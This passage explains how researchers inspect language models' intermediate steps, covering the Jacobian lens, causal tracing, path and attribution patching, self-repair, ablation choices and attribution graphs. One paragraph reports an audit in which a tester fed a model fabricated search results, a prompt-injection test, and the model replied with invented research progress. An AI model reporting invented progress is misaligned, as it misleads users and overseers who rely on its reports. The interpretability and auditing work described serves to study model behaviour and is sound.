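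The drawback is that the model keeps computing after the hidden state is pasted in. The hidden state might contain only "animal" and "spins webs", and the model might then infer "spider" while describing it. If the continuation includes a name, the hidden state contained enough information to produce that name, but the original run may never have produced it. Hidden states from early layers can also yield random text, which can match the expected answer by chance because it often mentions well-known countries and cities, and these are common answers to test questions.

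### The Jacobian lens

Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, has a newer method that corrects for rotations. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, measured which words a model becomes more likely to say, immediately or later in the text, when a hidden state changes slightly. For each layer ℓ they computed one table:

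J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t over many prompts, all positions t and all positions t′ ≥ t

The fraction is the Jacobian from the previous section, here running from layer ℓ at position t to the last layer at position t′. The average runs over a thousand texts of 128 tokens each. To read a hidden state, the lens multiplies it by this table and then applies the model's last step:

Jacobian lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J_ℓ · h))

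Without J_ℓ, this lens would be the logit lens. In the mortgage example, J_ℓ is the rotation, which turns (1, 0) into (0, 1), so this lens correctly gives "mortgage".

The table contains only slopes, so it is a first-order summary that treats everything the remaining layers do as a single linear step, although those layers contain many nonlinear steps. A lens that predicted the output better would be less useful for tracing intermediate steps. The tuned lens, an earlier method, trains a table for each layer to match the model's final output. On a question with Mars as the bridge and "red" as the answer, the tuned lens gave "red" from layer 38 onwards. (Gurnee and colleagues number layers from 0 to 100 whatever the model's real depth, so layer 38 is 38% of the way through.) The Jacobian lens gave "color", then "Mars", then "red". A trained table can learn that texts about Mars tend to end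 in "red" and show that answer before the model has computed it. The Jacobian lens does this much less because slopes measure the effect of changing the hidden state rather than what usually accompanies it.

The averaging matters because a hidden state's effect in one prompt depends both on what it stands for and on how the model uses it in that prompt. In the question about webs, a direction for spiders makes "8" more likely. Suppose that the same direction raises the score of "spider" by 1 in 500 of the thousand texts, and raises the score of "8" by 1 in only two of them. The average increase is 0.5 for "spider" and 0.002 for "8", so "spider" ranks far higher. The drawback is that the lens shows what a hidden state typically leads to, which may differ from what it led to in the case under investigation. Golden's tables in the previous section have the opposite limitation, since they are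 exact for one input but wrong for the next.

### From 21 to 42 to 49

Gurnee and colleagues gave Opus 4.5, one of Anthropic's larger models, the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", and it answered 49. The calculation has two intermediate results, 4 + 17 = 21 and 21 × 2 = 42, and the model wrote down neither. In roughly the first third of the model, the lens showed none of 21, 42 or 49 at the prompt's last token. Then all three rose in the lens's ranking together. The number 21 reached first place around layer 71, 42 about eight layers later, and 49 only in the last few layers.

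They then checked this order without using the lens. They took the average hidden state over many prompts in which the first sum came to some other number, subtracted the average hidden state over prompts in which it came to 21, and added the difference to the model's hidden state at one layer at a time. If the other number is 30, for instance, the model should now answer 30 × 2 + 7 = 67. Replacing 21 changed the answer around layer 71, but not at much earlier or later layers. Replacing 42 worked around layer 79, and replacing 49 worked only in the last few layers. The lens had found the three numbers at these same depths, so its readings are unlikely to be an accident of the method.

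In Sonnet 4.5, a smaller model, researchers substituted 63 for each of two intermediate values. When 63 replaced 42, the top answer became 70, which is 63 + 7. When it replaced 21, the top answer became 133, which is 63 × 2 + 7. Later layers therefore applied the remaining steps to the substituted number. If the direction for 63 had only pushed that number towards the output, the model would have answered 63 both times.

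### Swapping a spider for an ant

The lens gives every token its own direction at each layer, which is that token's row in W · J_ℓ. The swap measures how strongly a hidden state points along the directions of two tokens and exchanges the two values. If it measures 0.9 for "spider" and 0.1 for "ant", the swap makes them 0.1 and 0.9 and leaves the rest of the hidden state alone. (This is a form of patching, the subject of the next section.)

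For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers. After Gurnee and colleagues swapped "spider" for "ant" at every token position, the model's top answer changed from "8" to "6".

They repeated this on 50 two-hop prompts, picking each replacement at random from the same category as the true bridge. A swap counted as a success if the answer that fit the new bridge became the model's first choice. Swaps succeeded on 54% of prompts for Haiku 4.5, the smallest of the three models, and on 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

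The direction for "spider" may already contain some "8", so swapping in "ant" could change the answer directly. To check for this, Gurnee and colleagues also swapped the answers themselves and compared the layers at which each kind of swap worked. Swapping the bridge took effect about 17% earlier, at the median. If it had worked only because the bridge's direction contained the answer, both kinds of swap should have taken effect at the same depth.

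A stronger test measured how much of the model's own representation of the bridge the lens could read. For each of 90 two-hop prompts, the researchers found a direction for the bridge without using the lens. They averaged hidden states over varied prompts that all imply, say, China, and subtracted the average over all bridges. They then split this direction into a readable part, which was the best match they could build from 25 of the lens's token directions, and a remainder. The readable part made up only about 10–15% of the direction's variance.

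| What the researchers swapped | Answer followed the swap |
|---|---|
| The lens's own token directions | 60% |
| The readable part of the bridge's direction | 61% |
| The unreadable remainder | 28% |
| The remainder, with the readable part held fixed | 6% |

The small readable part had as much effect as the lens's own directions and more than twice as much as the remainder. The remainder's effect fell from 28% to 6% when the researchers stopped later layers from turning some of it into readable form, which suggests that it works mainly through the readable part. These results are good evidence that the lens finds numbers the model uses. They are weaker evidence about any single answer, because nearly four in ten swaps of the readable part didn't produce the expected answer, and the test doesn't show what produced the answer in those cases.

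Success also varied with the kind of concept. In another experiment, the researchers swapped one country, month, animal or number for another on prompts that asked for different facts about it. Replacing France with China correctly changed the capital, the language and the continent. Over all 192 trials, only 76 swaps succeeded, rising to 101 at double strength. Country swaps succeeded most often and number-word swaps least often.

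### Steps that leave no words behind

Some of what a model computes does not appear in the lens, or appears there but isn't used. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" inside the model. When they asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the answer changed from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo, but when they asked the model to continue the passage, it still wrote in fluent Spanish.

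Gurnee and colleagues found an even clearer case in text with lines of a fixed width. To break a line in the right place, a model has to keep track of how many characters it has written. Sonnet 4.5 did this well, but the lens showed no numbers unless the model had to report the count or use it in a further step. They conclude that practised, automatic processing can bypass the readable part of the model. For someone investigating a refused loan, an empty reading is therefore weak evidence that a factor played no part. If a model had learned to mark down applicants for a certain style of writing, that habit might never appear as a word.

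The lens can still reveal reasons that a model does not state in its output. In one audit, a tester gave Opus 4.5 fabricated search results about Anthropic disbanding its interpretability team. The model ignored them in its reply and reported invented research progress instead. Applied to the middle of the fabricated results, the lens gave "fake", "injection" and "fraud". Gurnee and colleagues infer that the model had recognised a prompt injection (text planted to manipulate a model) and left the results out for that reason. This is plausible, and few people would have guessed it from the reply, but the researchers describe no swap that tests it.

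### When the answer becomes readable first

In the arithmetic example, the steps became readable in the order a person would do them. Liu and colleagues found that this order does not always hold for longer chains of facts. They applied Patchscopes to GPT-J and Llama 3 8B, open models with 6 and 8 billion parameters, using questions from MQuAKE, a benchmark with chains of up to four facts. A question of this type would be "On which continent is the capital of the country where the director of *Jaws* was born?" The chain runs from *Jaws* to Steven Spielberg, the United States, Washington and North America.

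They kept only questions for which the model got both the full question and every single fact right. For each link in the chain they recorded the earliest layer at which Patchscopes produced its name, once at the subject (here *Jaws*) and once at the question's last token. These are the averages for four-hop questions:

| Model and position | First bridge | Second bridge | Third bridge | Answer |
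|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, subject | 5.4 | 3.6 | 8.2 | 9.9 |
| GPT-J, last token | 13.0 | 11.7 | 10.3 | 9.5 |
| Llama 3 8B, subject | 5.6 | 5.6 | 4.1 | 4.6 |
| Llama 3 8B, last token | 19.4 | 13.2 | 6.1 | 4.2 |

At the last token, the order is reversed in both models. This alone doesn't rule out step-by-step reasoning, because a model could identify Spielberg at the word *Jaws*, and the name would then not need to appear at the end of the question. A fairer comparison is between the answer at the last token and the first bridge at the subject. In GPT-J, the bridge comes first, at layer 5.4 compared with 9.5 for the answer. In Llama, the answer comes first, at layer 4.2 compared with 5.6 for the bridge. Liu and colleagues call this layer-order inversion.

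The average gap in Llama is small, and one of their filters for noisy readings shrinks it to 0.2 layers. Their counts of individual questions are more convincing. Among the 116 four-hop questions for which Patchscopes could read both items, the answer came strictly earlier in 70%, compared with 46% for three-hop questions and 37% for two-hop questions. The two-hop figure needs some caution because the bridge came more than five layers before the answer on average in those questions, so a good part of the reversals may be noise in single readings.

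Liu and colleagues attribute the inversion to association. A question that mentions *Jaws* and asks for a continent makes "North America" a good guess before the model has identified anyone. To test whether such guesses affect the output, they replaced hidden states with corrupted versions and measured how far the probability of the correct answer fell. Corrupting early layers at the last token did more damage than corrupting them at the subject in GPT-J, but much less in Llama. The early guess therefore seems to have had comparatively little influence on the final answer in Llama, the one model where the answer preceded the first bridge.

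The type of task probably matters more than model size in explaining why the steps came in order in Claude and out of order in Llama. Size can't be the whole explanation, since the transformer that Zhang and colleagues trained is far smaller than Llama and its bridge came before the answer. That model had learned invented facts paired at random, so it couldn't use associations to guess the answer. Arithmetic is similar, because it is hard to guess 49 from 4, 17, 2 and 7 without doing the sums. Answers to questions about famous people and countries are much easier to guess, and a model is more likely to guess when the chain is long.

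The probing method also contributes to the difference. Llama 3 8B has 32 layers, so layers 4 to 6 are in the first fifth of the model. In Claude, the Jacobian lens shows nothing intelligible that early. If Claude also formed a quick guess there, the lens would not show it. The two methods also time different events. Liu and colleagues recorded the first trace of a name, while the arithmetic example was based on when a number reached the top of the ranking. The same run can contain both a faint early guess and a later, properly computed answer. Researchers would need to apply both methods to the same model and questions to separate these explanations.

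Until then, the order in which words appear across the layers is not reliable evidence of the order of the reasoning. Even if "North America" appears before "Spielberg", the model may still have used "Spielberg" to reach its answer. Changing that intermediate step and checking whether the answer changes is a better test than noting the layer where it appears.

### How many steps fit without writing

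The more steps a model can take without writing them down, the more of its decision has to be traced through its layers. *ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, 2026) measured how many steps 15 open models could take with written reasoning switched off. Some of the questions chained real facts from Wikidata, a public database, such as "In what year was the director of Jaws born?" The paper reports results on these questions for three large models, DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron.

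When the models had to recall the facts from memory, they correctly answered 37–64% of two-hop questions and at most 12% of questions with four or more hops, even though they had recalled each underlying fact correctly when asked about it on its own. When the prompt supplied the facts under invented names, mixed with 16 decoy chains, all three models correctly answered every two-hop question and at least 94% of three-hop questions. Kimi's accuracy then fell to 81% at four hops, 58% at five and 29% at six. Using real names in the prompt, which let the models draw on memory as well, raised six-hop accuracy to 36–71%.

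A question's difficulty depends on more than the number of hops. Detkov and colleagues also gave models a random network of 50 to 60 points as a list of connections. The three large models could almost always name a point directly connected to the starting point, but could name one exactly two steps away in only 9–40% of cases. A chain of facts has one next link to look up at each stage, while the network requires a model to follow several branches and rule out every point that is also directly connected to the starting point.

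Smaller models that have had only their basic training struggle with much easier questions. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models with up to 8 billion parameters, most of them on a trillion tokens of text. Each test question gave three birth years and three statements such as "Bob was born in the same year as Ann", then asked for Bob's birth year. No model reliably beat the one-third accuracy expected from guessing. The largest transformers reached about 50%, but they lost most of that advantage when 500 tokens of unrelated text came first.

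Zhang and colleagues offer an explanation for why models fail to combine facts they have learned. In their small transformer, the lower layers found the bridge correctly, and the upper layers then had to look up a fact about it. Training on single facts had taught the lower layers to do such lookups, while the upper layers had mostly learned to convert a finished answer into output. Even when the model had learned both facts, it succeeded only if the second had already served as a second step in training questions. When the researchers ran the same layers a second time, so that both lookups used the same weights, the model succeeded on all types of question. The failures are more useful for understanding tracing, because they show that the correct bridge can be readable in a model that then fails to use it properly.

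When Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten strongest lens directions at each position, Sonnet 4.5 lost much of its ability to solve school maths problems directly. It did considerably better on the same problems when it could write out its reasoning, presumably because it no longer had to hold the intermediate results in its layers.

### Objections to the Jacobian lens

The lens can only produce single tokens, so "photosynthesis" appears as "phot" and "blackmail" as "black", and a concept without a common name may not appear at all. Gurnee and colleagues built an extension that covers about 12,700 whole words. They used it to replace Tchaikovsky with Beethoven inside the model, which changed the model's answer about the composer's nationality from Russian to German. The same swap failed when they used the lens's fragments of the two names. But the extension sometimes shows the final answer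 instead of an intermediate step, as the tuned lens does.

Even with longer words, a reading would still be a list with no grammar. A reading of "income", "debt" and "high" on a loan application would not show whether income or debt was high. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge this, and also report that some readings make no sense to them.

In the first third of the model, the readings are mostly noise. Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether those layers contain nothing the model could put into words, or whether the lens fails because a single averaged table can't bridge so many layers. The Patchscopes results from Llama give some reason to think the lens is failing, though that method also has trouble with noise in early layers.

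In an independent test on GPT-2, the Jacobian lens did worse than the logit lens at identifying the token that the model would predict next. The logit lens ranked that token higher at all 11 layers tested in the small model (124 million parameters) and at 22 of 23 in the medium one (355 million). Fitting the Jacobian lens on more text didn't help. Gurnee and colleagues had already found their lens to be the worst of the three at predicting the next token, and they consider this a tradeoff for showing intermediate steps. Its worse performance on the tokens after that is more concerning, because its table averages over later positions. But neither comparison tested whether the lenses could reveal an unspoken bridge such as "spider", and models this small may have few of them. Still, the results are a good reason not to assume that the Jacobian lens works on every model.

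The method has done better on larger open models. Neuronpedia, a website that hosts interpretability tools, offers ready-made lenses for 36 models, the largest of which is Llama 70B. Its lens for a Qwen model ranks "spiders" first on the question about webs. According to Neuronpedia, swaps are easy to overdo in smaller models.

Anthropic asked an outside interpretability researcher for a public review. With two colleagues, the reviewer reproduced several of the findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, using only 25 texts for the average. The reviewer considers the swaps and the arithmetic example strong evidence that models store intermediate results in a form that many later steps can use, but is more reserved about the lens, treating it as an approximation with misses and false alarms. On some Qwen prompts, swapping the answer worked about as well as swapping the bridge, so the two were less clearly separate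 than in Claude. The reviewer recommends using the lens to come up with explanations and other methods to confirm them.

According to the review, the lens shows which intermediate results a model holds, but mostly not how the model computed them. For example, when Sonnet 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, swapping the directions for 4 or 17 had essentially no effect on its answer, but swapping the direction for 21 changed it. The model must have added 4 and 17 somewhere the lens can't read, so the lens can trace the calculation back only as far as 21.

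## Testing a suspected step by changing it

A hidden state can contain information that the model never uses. A language model that reads a loan application will probably represent the applicant's first name somewhere in its layers, but its decision may not depend on the name. Kendiukhov (2025), in *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models*, makes this point about probes, small classifiers trained to predict a property, such as a word's part of speech, from a model's hidden states. A successful probe shows that the property correlates with the hidden states, but not that the model relies on it to choose its next word.

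Researchers test a suspected step by changing it and checking whether the answer changes. In patching, they overwrite one internal value during a run, usually with the value from a different run, and let the remaining layers continue. The swap of "spider" for "ant" is an example.

### Three runs of the same model

The best-known version is causal tracing, which Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. It involves running the model three times. The numbers here come from an example in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) that uses the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of".

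1. In the clean run, the model reads the prompt normally and the software stores every hidden state. The model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923.
2. In the corrupted run, the software adds random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle", so the model no longer knows which building the prompt is about. The probability of "Seattle" falls to 0.001.
3. In the restored run, the noise stays, but at one token and one layer the software puts back the value from the clean run. All later layers compute as usual.

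If the probability rises again in the third run, the restored value carried information that the model can use to reach "Seattle". The share of the loss that it recovers is

share recovered = (P_restored − P_corrupted) ÷ (P_clean − P_corrupted)

Suppose restoring one hidden state brings the probability back to 0.60. The share of the lost probability recovered is then (0.60 − 0.001) ÷ (0.923 − 0.001), or about 65%. Repeating the third run for every token and layer gives a map of where the information was. The shares on this map don't add up to 100%, because the same information passes through many layers and restoring it at any of them can recover the answer.

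Researchers also patch in the opposite direction, putting a corrupted value into a clean run. According to Kendiukhov, restoring a component's clean value tests whether the component is sufficient for the answer, while removing it tests whether the component is necessary. The two tests can give opposite results. In the OR gate from earlier, restoring one input brings back the approval, but removing one input changes nothing. In the AND gate, restoring one input changes nothing, but removing one input blocks the approval. Testing in both directions therefore distinguishes the two gates, which Shapley values could not do.

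### Total, direct and indirect effects

A change to one component can reach the output by several routes. Mediation analysis, a branch of causal statistics, separates them. Suppose that an attention head, A, adds 4 to the score of "Seattle". (An attention layer consists of several heads, each with its own queries, keys and values.) A later MLP layer, M, reads what A wrote and adds half as much again, so M adds 2 and the score is 6. We now replace A's value with A′ = 0. Writing Y for the score and M(A) for the value that M takes in response to A, the three effects are

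total effect = Y(A′, M(A′)) − Y(A, M(A)) = 0 − 6 = −6

direct effect = Y(A′, M(A)) − Y(A, M(A)) = 2 − 6 = −4

indirect effect = Y(A, M(A′)) − Y(A, M(A)) = 4 − 6 = −2

We measure the total effect by letting M respond to the change. We measure the direct effect by holding M at its old value of 2, and the indirect effect by leaving A unchanged and giving M the value it would have had without A. The direct and indirect effects add up to the total here because every step is additive, but they often don't in a network with nonlinear steps.

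*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) points out that two common measures of a component's importance capture different effects. Translating the component's output into token scores with the logit lens approximates its direct effect, while removing the component and running the rest of the model measures its total effect.

Causal tracing changes the subject of the sentence and treats a hidden state as the intermediate step. The total effect is how much probability the correct answer loses when the subject is corrupted. The indirect effect is how much of that probability is recovered by restoring one hidden state to its value from the uncorrupted run.

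### Where a model recalls a fact, and where to edit it

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 factual statements through GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Corrupting the subject of a statement lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the hidden state after layer 15 at the subject's last token recovered 8.7 points, nearly half of the drop. At that token, restoring only what the MLP layers had added recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. They concluded that MLP layers in the middle of the model retrieve facts about a subject once the model has processed its full name, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt.

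They then used this finding to change facts with a method called ROME, which rewrites the weights of one MLP layer so that, for example, the model outputs "Paris" as the location of the Space Needle. It worked well, which seemed to confirm that they had found where the model stores its facts.

Hase and colleagues tested whether editing works best at the layers where causal tracing locates a fact, using 652 facts known to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. For each fact, they compared how much probability a layer recovered in causal tracing with how well an edit at that layer worked. If the idea is right, the two measures should rise together. At layer 6, where ROME edits are usually made in this model, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding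 the tracing result raised this only to 94.8%.

Part of the explanation is that ROME's average success was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, which left little variation for tracing to predict. But the finding also held for other editing methods and other measures, such as whether an edit carried over to rephrased prompts. Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override what the model accumulates at others. They don't reject causal tracing, but they think it answers a different question from editing. Being able to reverse an answer by altering a layer is therefore poor evidence that the layer produced the answer.

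Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, repeated the tracing on four newer models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Two were diffusion models, which start from a row of blanks and fill them in over several rounds instead of writing from left to right. They found the same site in all four, in the early-to-middle MLP layers at the last token of the subject, though it was weaker and more spread out in the diffusion models. The best layers for editing overlapped with this site but didn't match it exactly, so Park and Jo chose the layers by trying out edits.

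### Following a single route

Restoring a hidden state can affect every later computation that depends on it. To find out which of these computations mattered, Meng and colleagues restored a clean hidden state at the subject's last token but froze the later MLP layers at that token at their corrupted values, so that these layers couldn't respond. Restoring the lowest layers then no longer helped, while restoring higher layers worked about as well as before. Freezing attention instead didn't produce this pattern. The model evidently needed the middle MLP layers to turn the early information into an answer.

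Path patching does the reverse, sending a change down one chosen route while everything else keeps its clean value. Because the residual stream is a sum, researchers can test the route from a sender to a receiver by replacing one term in the receiver's copy of it:

receiver's new input = old input − sender's clean output + sender's corrupted output

The receiver computes its output from the edited input, and later layers respond to that output. All other components still receive the sender's clean value. In the example with A and M, editing only M's input lowers M from 2 to 0 and the score from 6 to 4, which isolates the indirect effect of −2. When there are several later components, path patching can divide the indirect effect among them. Testing each route takes one more run after the clean and corrupted runs.

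GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and one MLP. It has 32,491 direct connections among the input, these components and the output, counting connections to each head's query, key and value separately.

ACDC (automatic circuit discovery), a method from 2023, searches the direct connections for a circuit, a small part of the network that can do a given task nearly as well as the whole. It starts at the output and works backwards. At each connection it substitutes the corrupted value and compares the model's predicted probabilities with the original ones. If the difference is below a threshold, ACDC permanently deletes the connection; otherwise it keeps it. This takes up to one run per connection. The order of testing can affect the result. In an OR gate, where either of two inputs is enough to produce the output, ACDC deletes whichever input it tests first and keeps the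 second, so the resulting circuit shows only one of the two causes.

Attribution patching replaces all these runs with an estimate based on first-order effects. For every component at once, it calculates

estimated effect = (corrupted value − clean value) × slope of the output with respect to that value

One backward pass, the calculation that developers also use in training, gives the slopes for the entire network. A has a clean value of 4, a corrupted value of 0 and a slope of 1.5 (1 directly and 0.5 through M), so its estimated effect is −4 × 1.5 = −6, which is exactly the total effect. The calculation for a connection is the same, except that it uses the slope at the receiver's input.

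| Method | Runs for one pair of prompts in GPT-2 small |
|---|---|
| Patching each head and MLP separately | 2, plus 156 |
| Path patching every direct connection | 2, plus 32,491 |
| ACDC | 2, plus up to 32,491 |
| Attribution patching, all components or connections | 2 forward and 1 backward |

The estimate is exact only where the network responds linearly, and it has the weaknesses of gradients described earlier. It works best for picking out a few dozen candidates, which researchers can then test with actual patching.

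### When other parts make up for the loss

Suppose now that M is a backup, which computes ReLU(3 − A). While A adds 4, M adds nothing, and the score is 4. When we set A to 0, M adds 3 and the score drops only to 3. A's direct effect is −4 but its total effect is −1, so a removal test would suggest that A hardly mattered, although A had supplied the entire score. (Attribution patching gives −4, because M's slope is zero in the clean run, so it misses the backup altogether.)

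Language models can partly compensate for the removal of a layer. McGrath and colleagues removed attention layers one at a time from a 7-billion-parameter model while it completed 1,209 factual statements. In one example, attention layer 20 contributed more after they removed layer 18. They called this the Hydra effect. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the score of the leading answer, also lowered it less. These two responses were strongest in the middle layers, where they made up for about 70% of the drop in the answer's score.

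In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), Rushing and Nanda found the same for single attention heads, on ordinary text and in several families of models. They measured it as

self-repair = change in the score − change in the head's direct effect

If a head contributes 0.5 to the score of the right word, but removing it lowers that score by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Self-repair varied greatly between tokens, and sometimes exceeded the head's own contribution, so the model did better without the head. A fixed correction, such as assuming that 70% of every loss is repaired, would therefore not give a head's true importance.

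Some of this repair comes from rescaling, without any backup. Before turning the residual stream into scores, a model divides it by a number proportional to its length. Removing a head usually shortens the vector, so the model divides by less and everything that remains gets larger. Suppose the right word has a score of 15, and the head contributes 0.5 of it. Removing the head leaves 14.5. If rescaling then amplifies this by 2%, the score becomes 14.79, so it drops by 0.21 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling may account for about 30% of self-repair.

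Layers also counteract each other in an intact model. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream, using a score of 1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated directions and −1 for opposite ones. In five of seven families of open models, including Llama 3 and Gemma, the average was about −0.2. If two layers write vectors of equal length, the second then cancels about a fifth of what the first wrote. The second layer also adjusts its correction to the strength of the first layer's output. Patching a layer therefore changes both its contribution and the next layer's correction. GPT-2, the test model in many patching experiments, was one of the two families without this pattern, so results from it may not carry over to newer models.

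McGrath and colleagues recommend examining how later layers respond when a component is removed, instead of relying on the total effect alone. They leave open whether the responsible component is the one that acted in the intact model or the ones that would have compensated for its removal. For someone contesting a decision, it should be the one that acted, because the backups contributed nothing to the decision she received. The direct effect is then the more relevant measure for the last steps before the output, but it can't be used alone for earlier steps, which affect the output almost entirely through other components.

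### Causes that work together

When one component backs up another, testing components one at a time misses joint causes. In the example above, removing A alone causes a drop of 1 and removing M alone causes none, but removing both causes a drop of 4. Yan, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models*, measured such joint effects in GPT-2 small by patching pairs of attention heads or MLP layers and subtracting the two separate effects from the combined effect. Some pairs had a larger effect together than the sum of their separate effects, and others had a smaller one.

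The obvious remedy is to patch whole groups, but there are more than 700 trillion ways to choose ten of GPT-2 small's 144 heads. A greedy search avoids most of them by finding the best single component, then the best one to add to it, and so on. To choose S components out of N, this takes about

N × S − S × (S + 1) ÷ 2

runs over the whole set of test sentences, compared with N runs for ranking the components one by one. Choosing 40% of the 384 heads in GPT-2 medium comes to about 47,000 runs.

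Yan and colleagues instead give each component a dial, m, between 0 and 1:

value used = (1 − m) × the component's own value + m × its value from the altered prompt

They adjust all the dials together by following the gradient, with a penalty that gradually pushes each dial to 0 or 1, and most to 0. One of their tests, on gender stereotypes, used prompts such as "The technician told the customer that she" and altered them by replacing "she" with "he". They looked for the heads in GPT-2 medium that, when patched, most increased the relative probability of a continuation that goes against the stereotype. These are the results for a fifth of the heads; the times are for each method's full search.

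| Method | Relative increase | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking heads one by one | 0.201 | 2.8 |
| Greedy search | 0.224 | 357 |
| Dials | 0.218 | 1.6 |

Allowing for joint effects improved the result by only about a tenth for attention heads, but by far more for MLP neurons. After prompts like "The nurse said that", patching up to 5% of the neurons in GPT-2 medium raised the odds of "he" over "she" about 100-fold when the researchers picked neurons one by one, and 68 million-fold on average when they used the dials. Odds can rise that far only if the probability of "she" falls almost to zero. The method found a combination of neurons that controls the output, as it was designed to do, but such an extreme result is weak evidence that these neurons work together this way in an ordinary run.

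### Values the model would never produce

Every patch needs a value to replace the original. Zero is not a neutral choice, because a head rarely if ever outputs a vector of zeros in normal operation, and the later layers never learned to handle one. The alternatives are the head's average output (mean ablation) and its output on some other real text (resample ablation).

Rushing and Nanda compared resampling, averaging and zeroing on one head in a small model, Pythia-160M, looking at the tokens where that head contributed most. The model's rescaling amplified what remained on 91% of these tokens after resampling, 99% after averaging and 100% after zeroing. Zeroing another head sometimes raised the correct word's score even though the head had been supporting that word. In such cases the test measures the model's response to an unusual input as well as the effect of losing the head.

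Resampling keeps each value realistic, but the combination may still be one that no prompt would produce, because one head's output now comes from a different text than the others'. The effect also depends on which text supplies the replacement. McGrath and colleagues drew replacements from 15 other prompts for each test, found that the effects varied widely, and advise averaging over a reasonably large sample.

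The choice of corrupted prompt determines what a test can find. Kendiukhov describes a pair of prompts about the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum, where a successful patch changes the answer from "Rome" to "Paris". Both are famous landmarks in European capitals, so a component that only encodes "landmark" has nearly the same value in both runs, and patching it has little effect. If we instead scramble the name with noise, as in causal tracing, the model loses that information too, and the same component may appear important. Both results are valid, because the first test isolates why the model answered Paris rather than Rome, while the second also covers why it answered with a city at all.

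Meng and colleagues report that their findings held up under different noise settings. This suggests that the findings don't depend on the amount of noise, but it doesn't settle whether noise was the right comparison. An audit trail that includes a patching result should therefore also include the corrupted prompt. In a loan decision, for example, replacing the applicant with someone who has half her debt would reveal steps that depend on debt, but would miss steps that depend on her address if both applicants live on the same street.

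### A carry that researchers could read but not change

Addition is a good test of all these methods because we know what the intermediate steps should be. In 25 + 31 = 56, nothing carries from the units to the tens. In 48 + 28 = 76, the units digit is also 6, but a 1 carries to the tens. If a model stores the carry as a separate value, patching the carry from the second problem into the first should change the answer from 56 to 66, which is not the correct answer to either problem.

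Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, tried this with four-digit problems on an early and a late post-training version of Olmo 3 7B. At the end of the prompt, probes identified whether a column would receive a carry with 71–74% accuracy, compared with 57% for always guessing the more common answer. But pushing the hidden state along the direction the probe had found had no more effect than pushing it in random directions.

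Dalton then tried three other interventions:

- **Replaying written reasoning.** Each version received reasoning that the other had written. This clearly affected the answers. On ten problems that both versions could solve unaided, the early version had written reasoning that ended in a wrong answer. Given that reasoning, the early version repeated the error all ten times and the late version seven times. But there was no reliable sign that the later training had changed how a model responds to the source of its reasoning.
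- **Searching for the carry.** An algorithm learned which part of the hidden state to swap between two problems. Although it settled on about half of the 4,096 dimensions, the swap produced the predicted answer in only 1.6% of 64 test pairs for the early version and 12.5% for the late one.
- **Patching directly.** Replacing the hidden states of the eight tokens just before the relevant column, at layer 27, never produced the predicted answer in 64 pairs.

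According to Dalton, these results did not support a "simple, checkpoint-specific causal account" of how the model carries. They also don't show that information about the carry is absent or that the model doesn't use it. The model may spread the carry over more tokens or layers than the patch covered, store it in a form that a linear swap can't isolate, or handle it differently depending on how it reasons through a problem. The search may also have settled on a poor solution or covered the wrong places. And the model may not use a carry in the schoolbook sense, in which case no patch could have changed it.

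## Mapping the steps of one answer with attribution graphs

Patching can only test a step that someone has already thought of. Dalton looked for a carry because people carry when they add, but a language model may add differently. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) mapped how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, works out 36 + 59, and found parallel routes. One route handled only the last digits. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 fed a feature for that pair, which favoured answers ending in 5. The other routes produced a rough estimate of the sum, about 92. The number near 92 that ends in 5 is 95, so this way of adding needs no separate carry.

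When the researchers suppressed the features for a last digit of 6, the model answered 98, which has the right tens digit and ends in 8, as 9 + 9 does. When they suppressed the features for 9 instead, it answered 91, but by the same logic it should have answered 92, since 6 + 6 ends in 2. The mechanism is therefore less simple than the first result suggests.

An attribution graph maps how a model produced one output token from one prompt. It shows which features contributed to which others on the way to the output, and by how much. Researchers can build the graph without guessing these routes in advance.

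### Replacing neurons with features

A map of neurons would be hard to read, because superposition spreads each concept over many of them. Ameisen and colleagues therefore train a second network, called a transcoder, whose units are easier to name. It learns to predict an MLP's output from the MLP's input, using far more units than the MLP has neurons but keeping nearly all of them at zero for any given token. These units are the features. (A sparse autoencoder, an older relative, breaks a vector into features in the same sparse way but only describes what the model holds at one point. A transcoder stands in for a step of the computation, so it can show how one feature affects the next.)

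An ordinary transcoder covers one layer. Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

features at layer ℓ: a_ℓ = JumpReLU(E_ℓ · x_ℓ)

predicted MLP output at layer ℓ: ŷ_ℓ = D_1→ℓ · a_1 + D_2→ℓ · a_2 + … + D_ℓ→ℓ · a_ℓ

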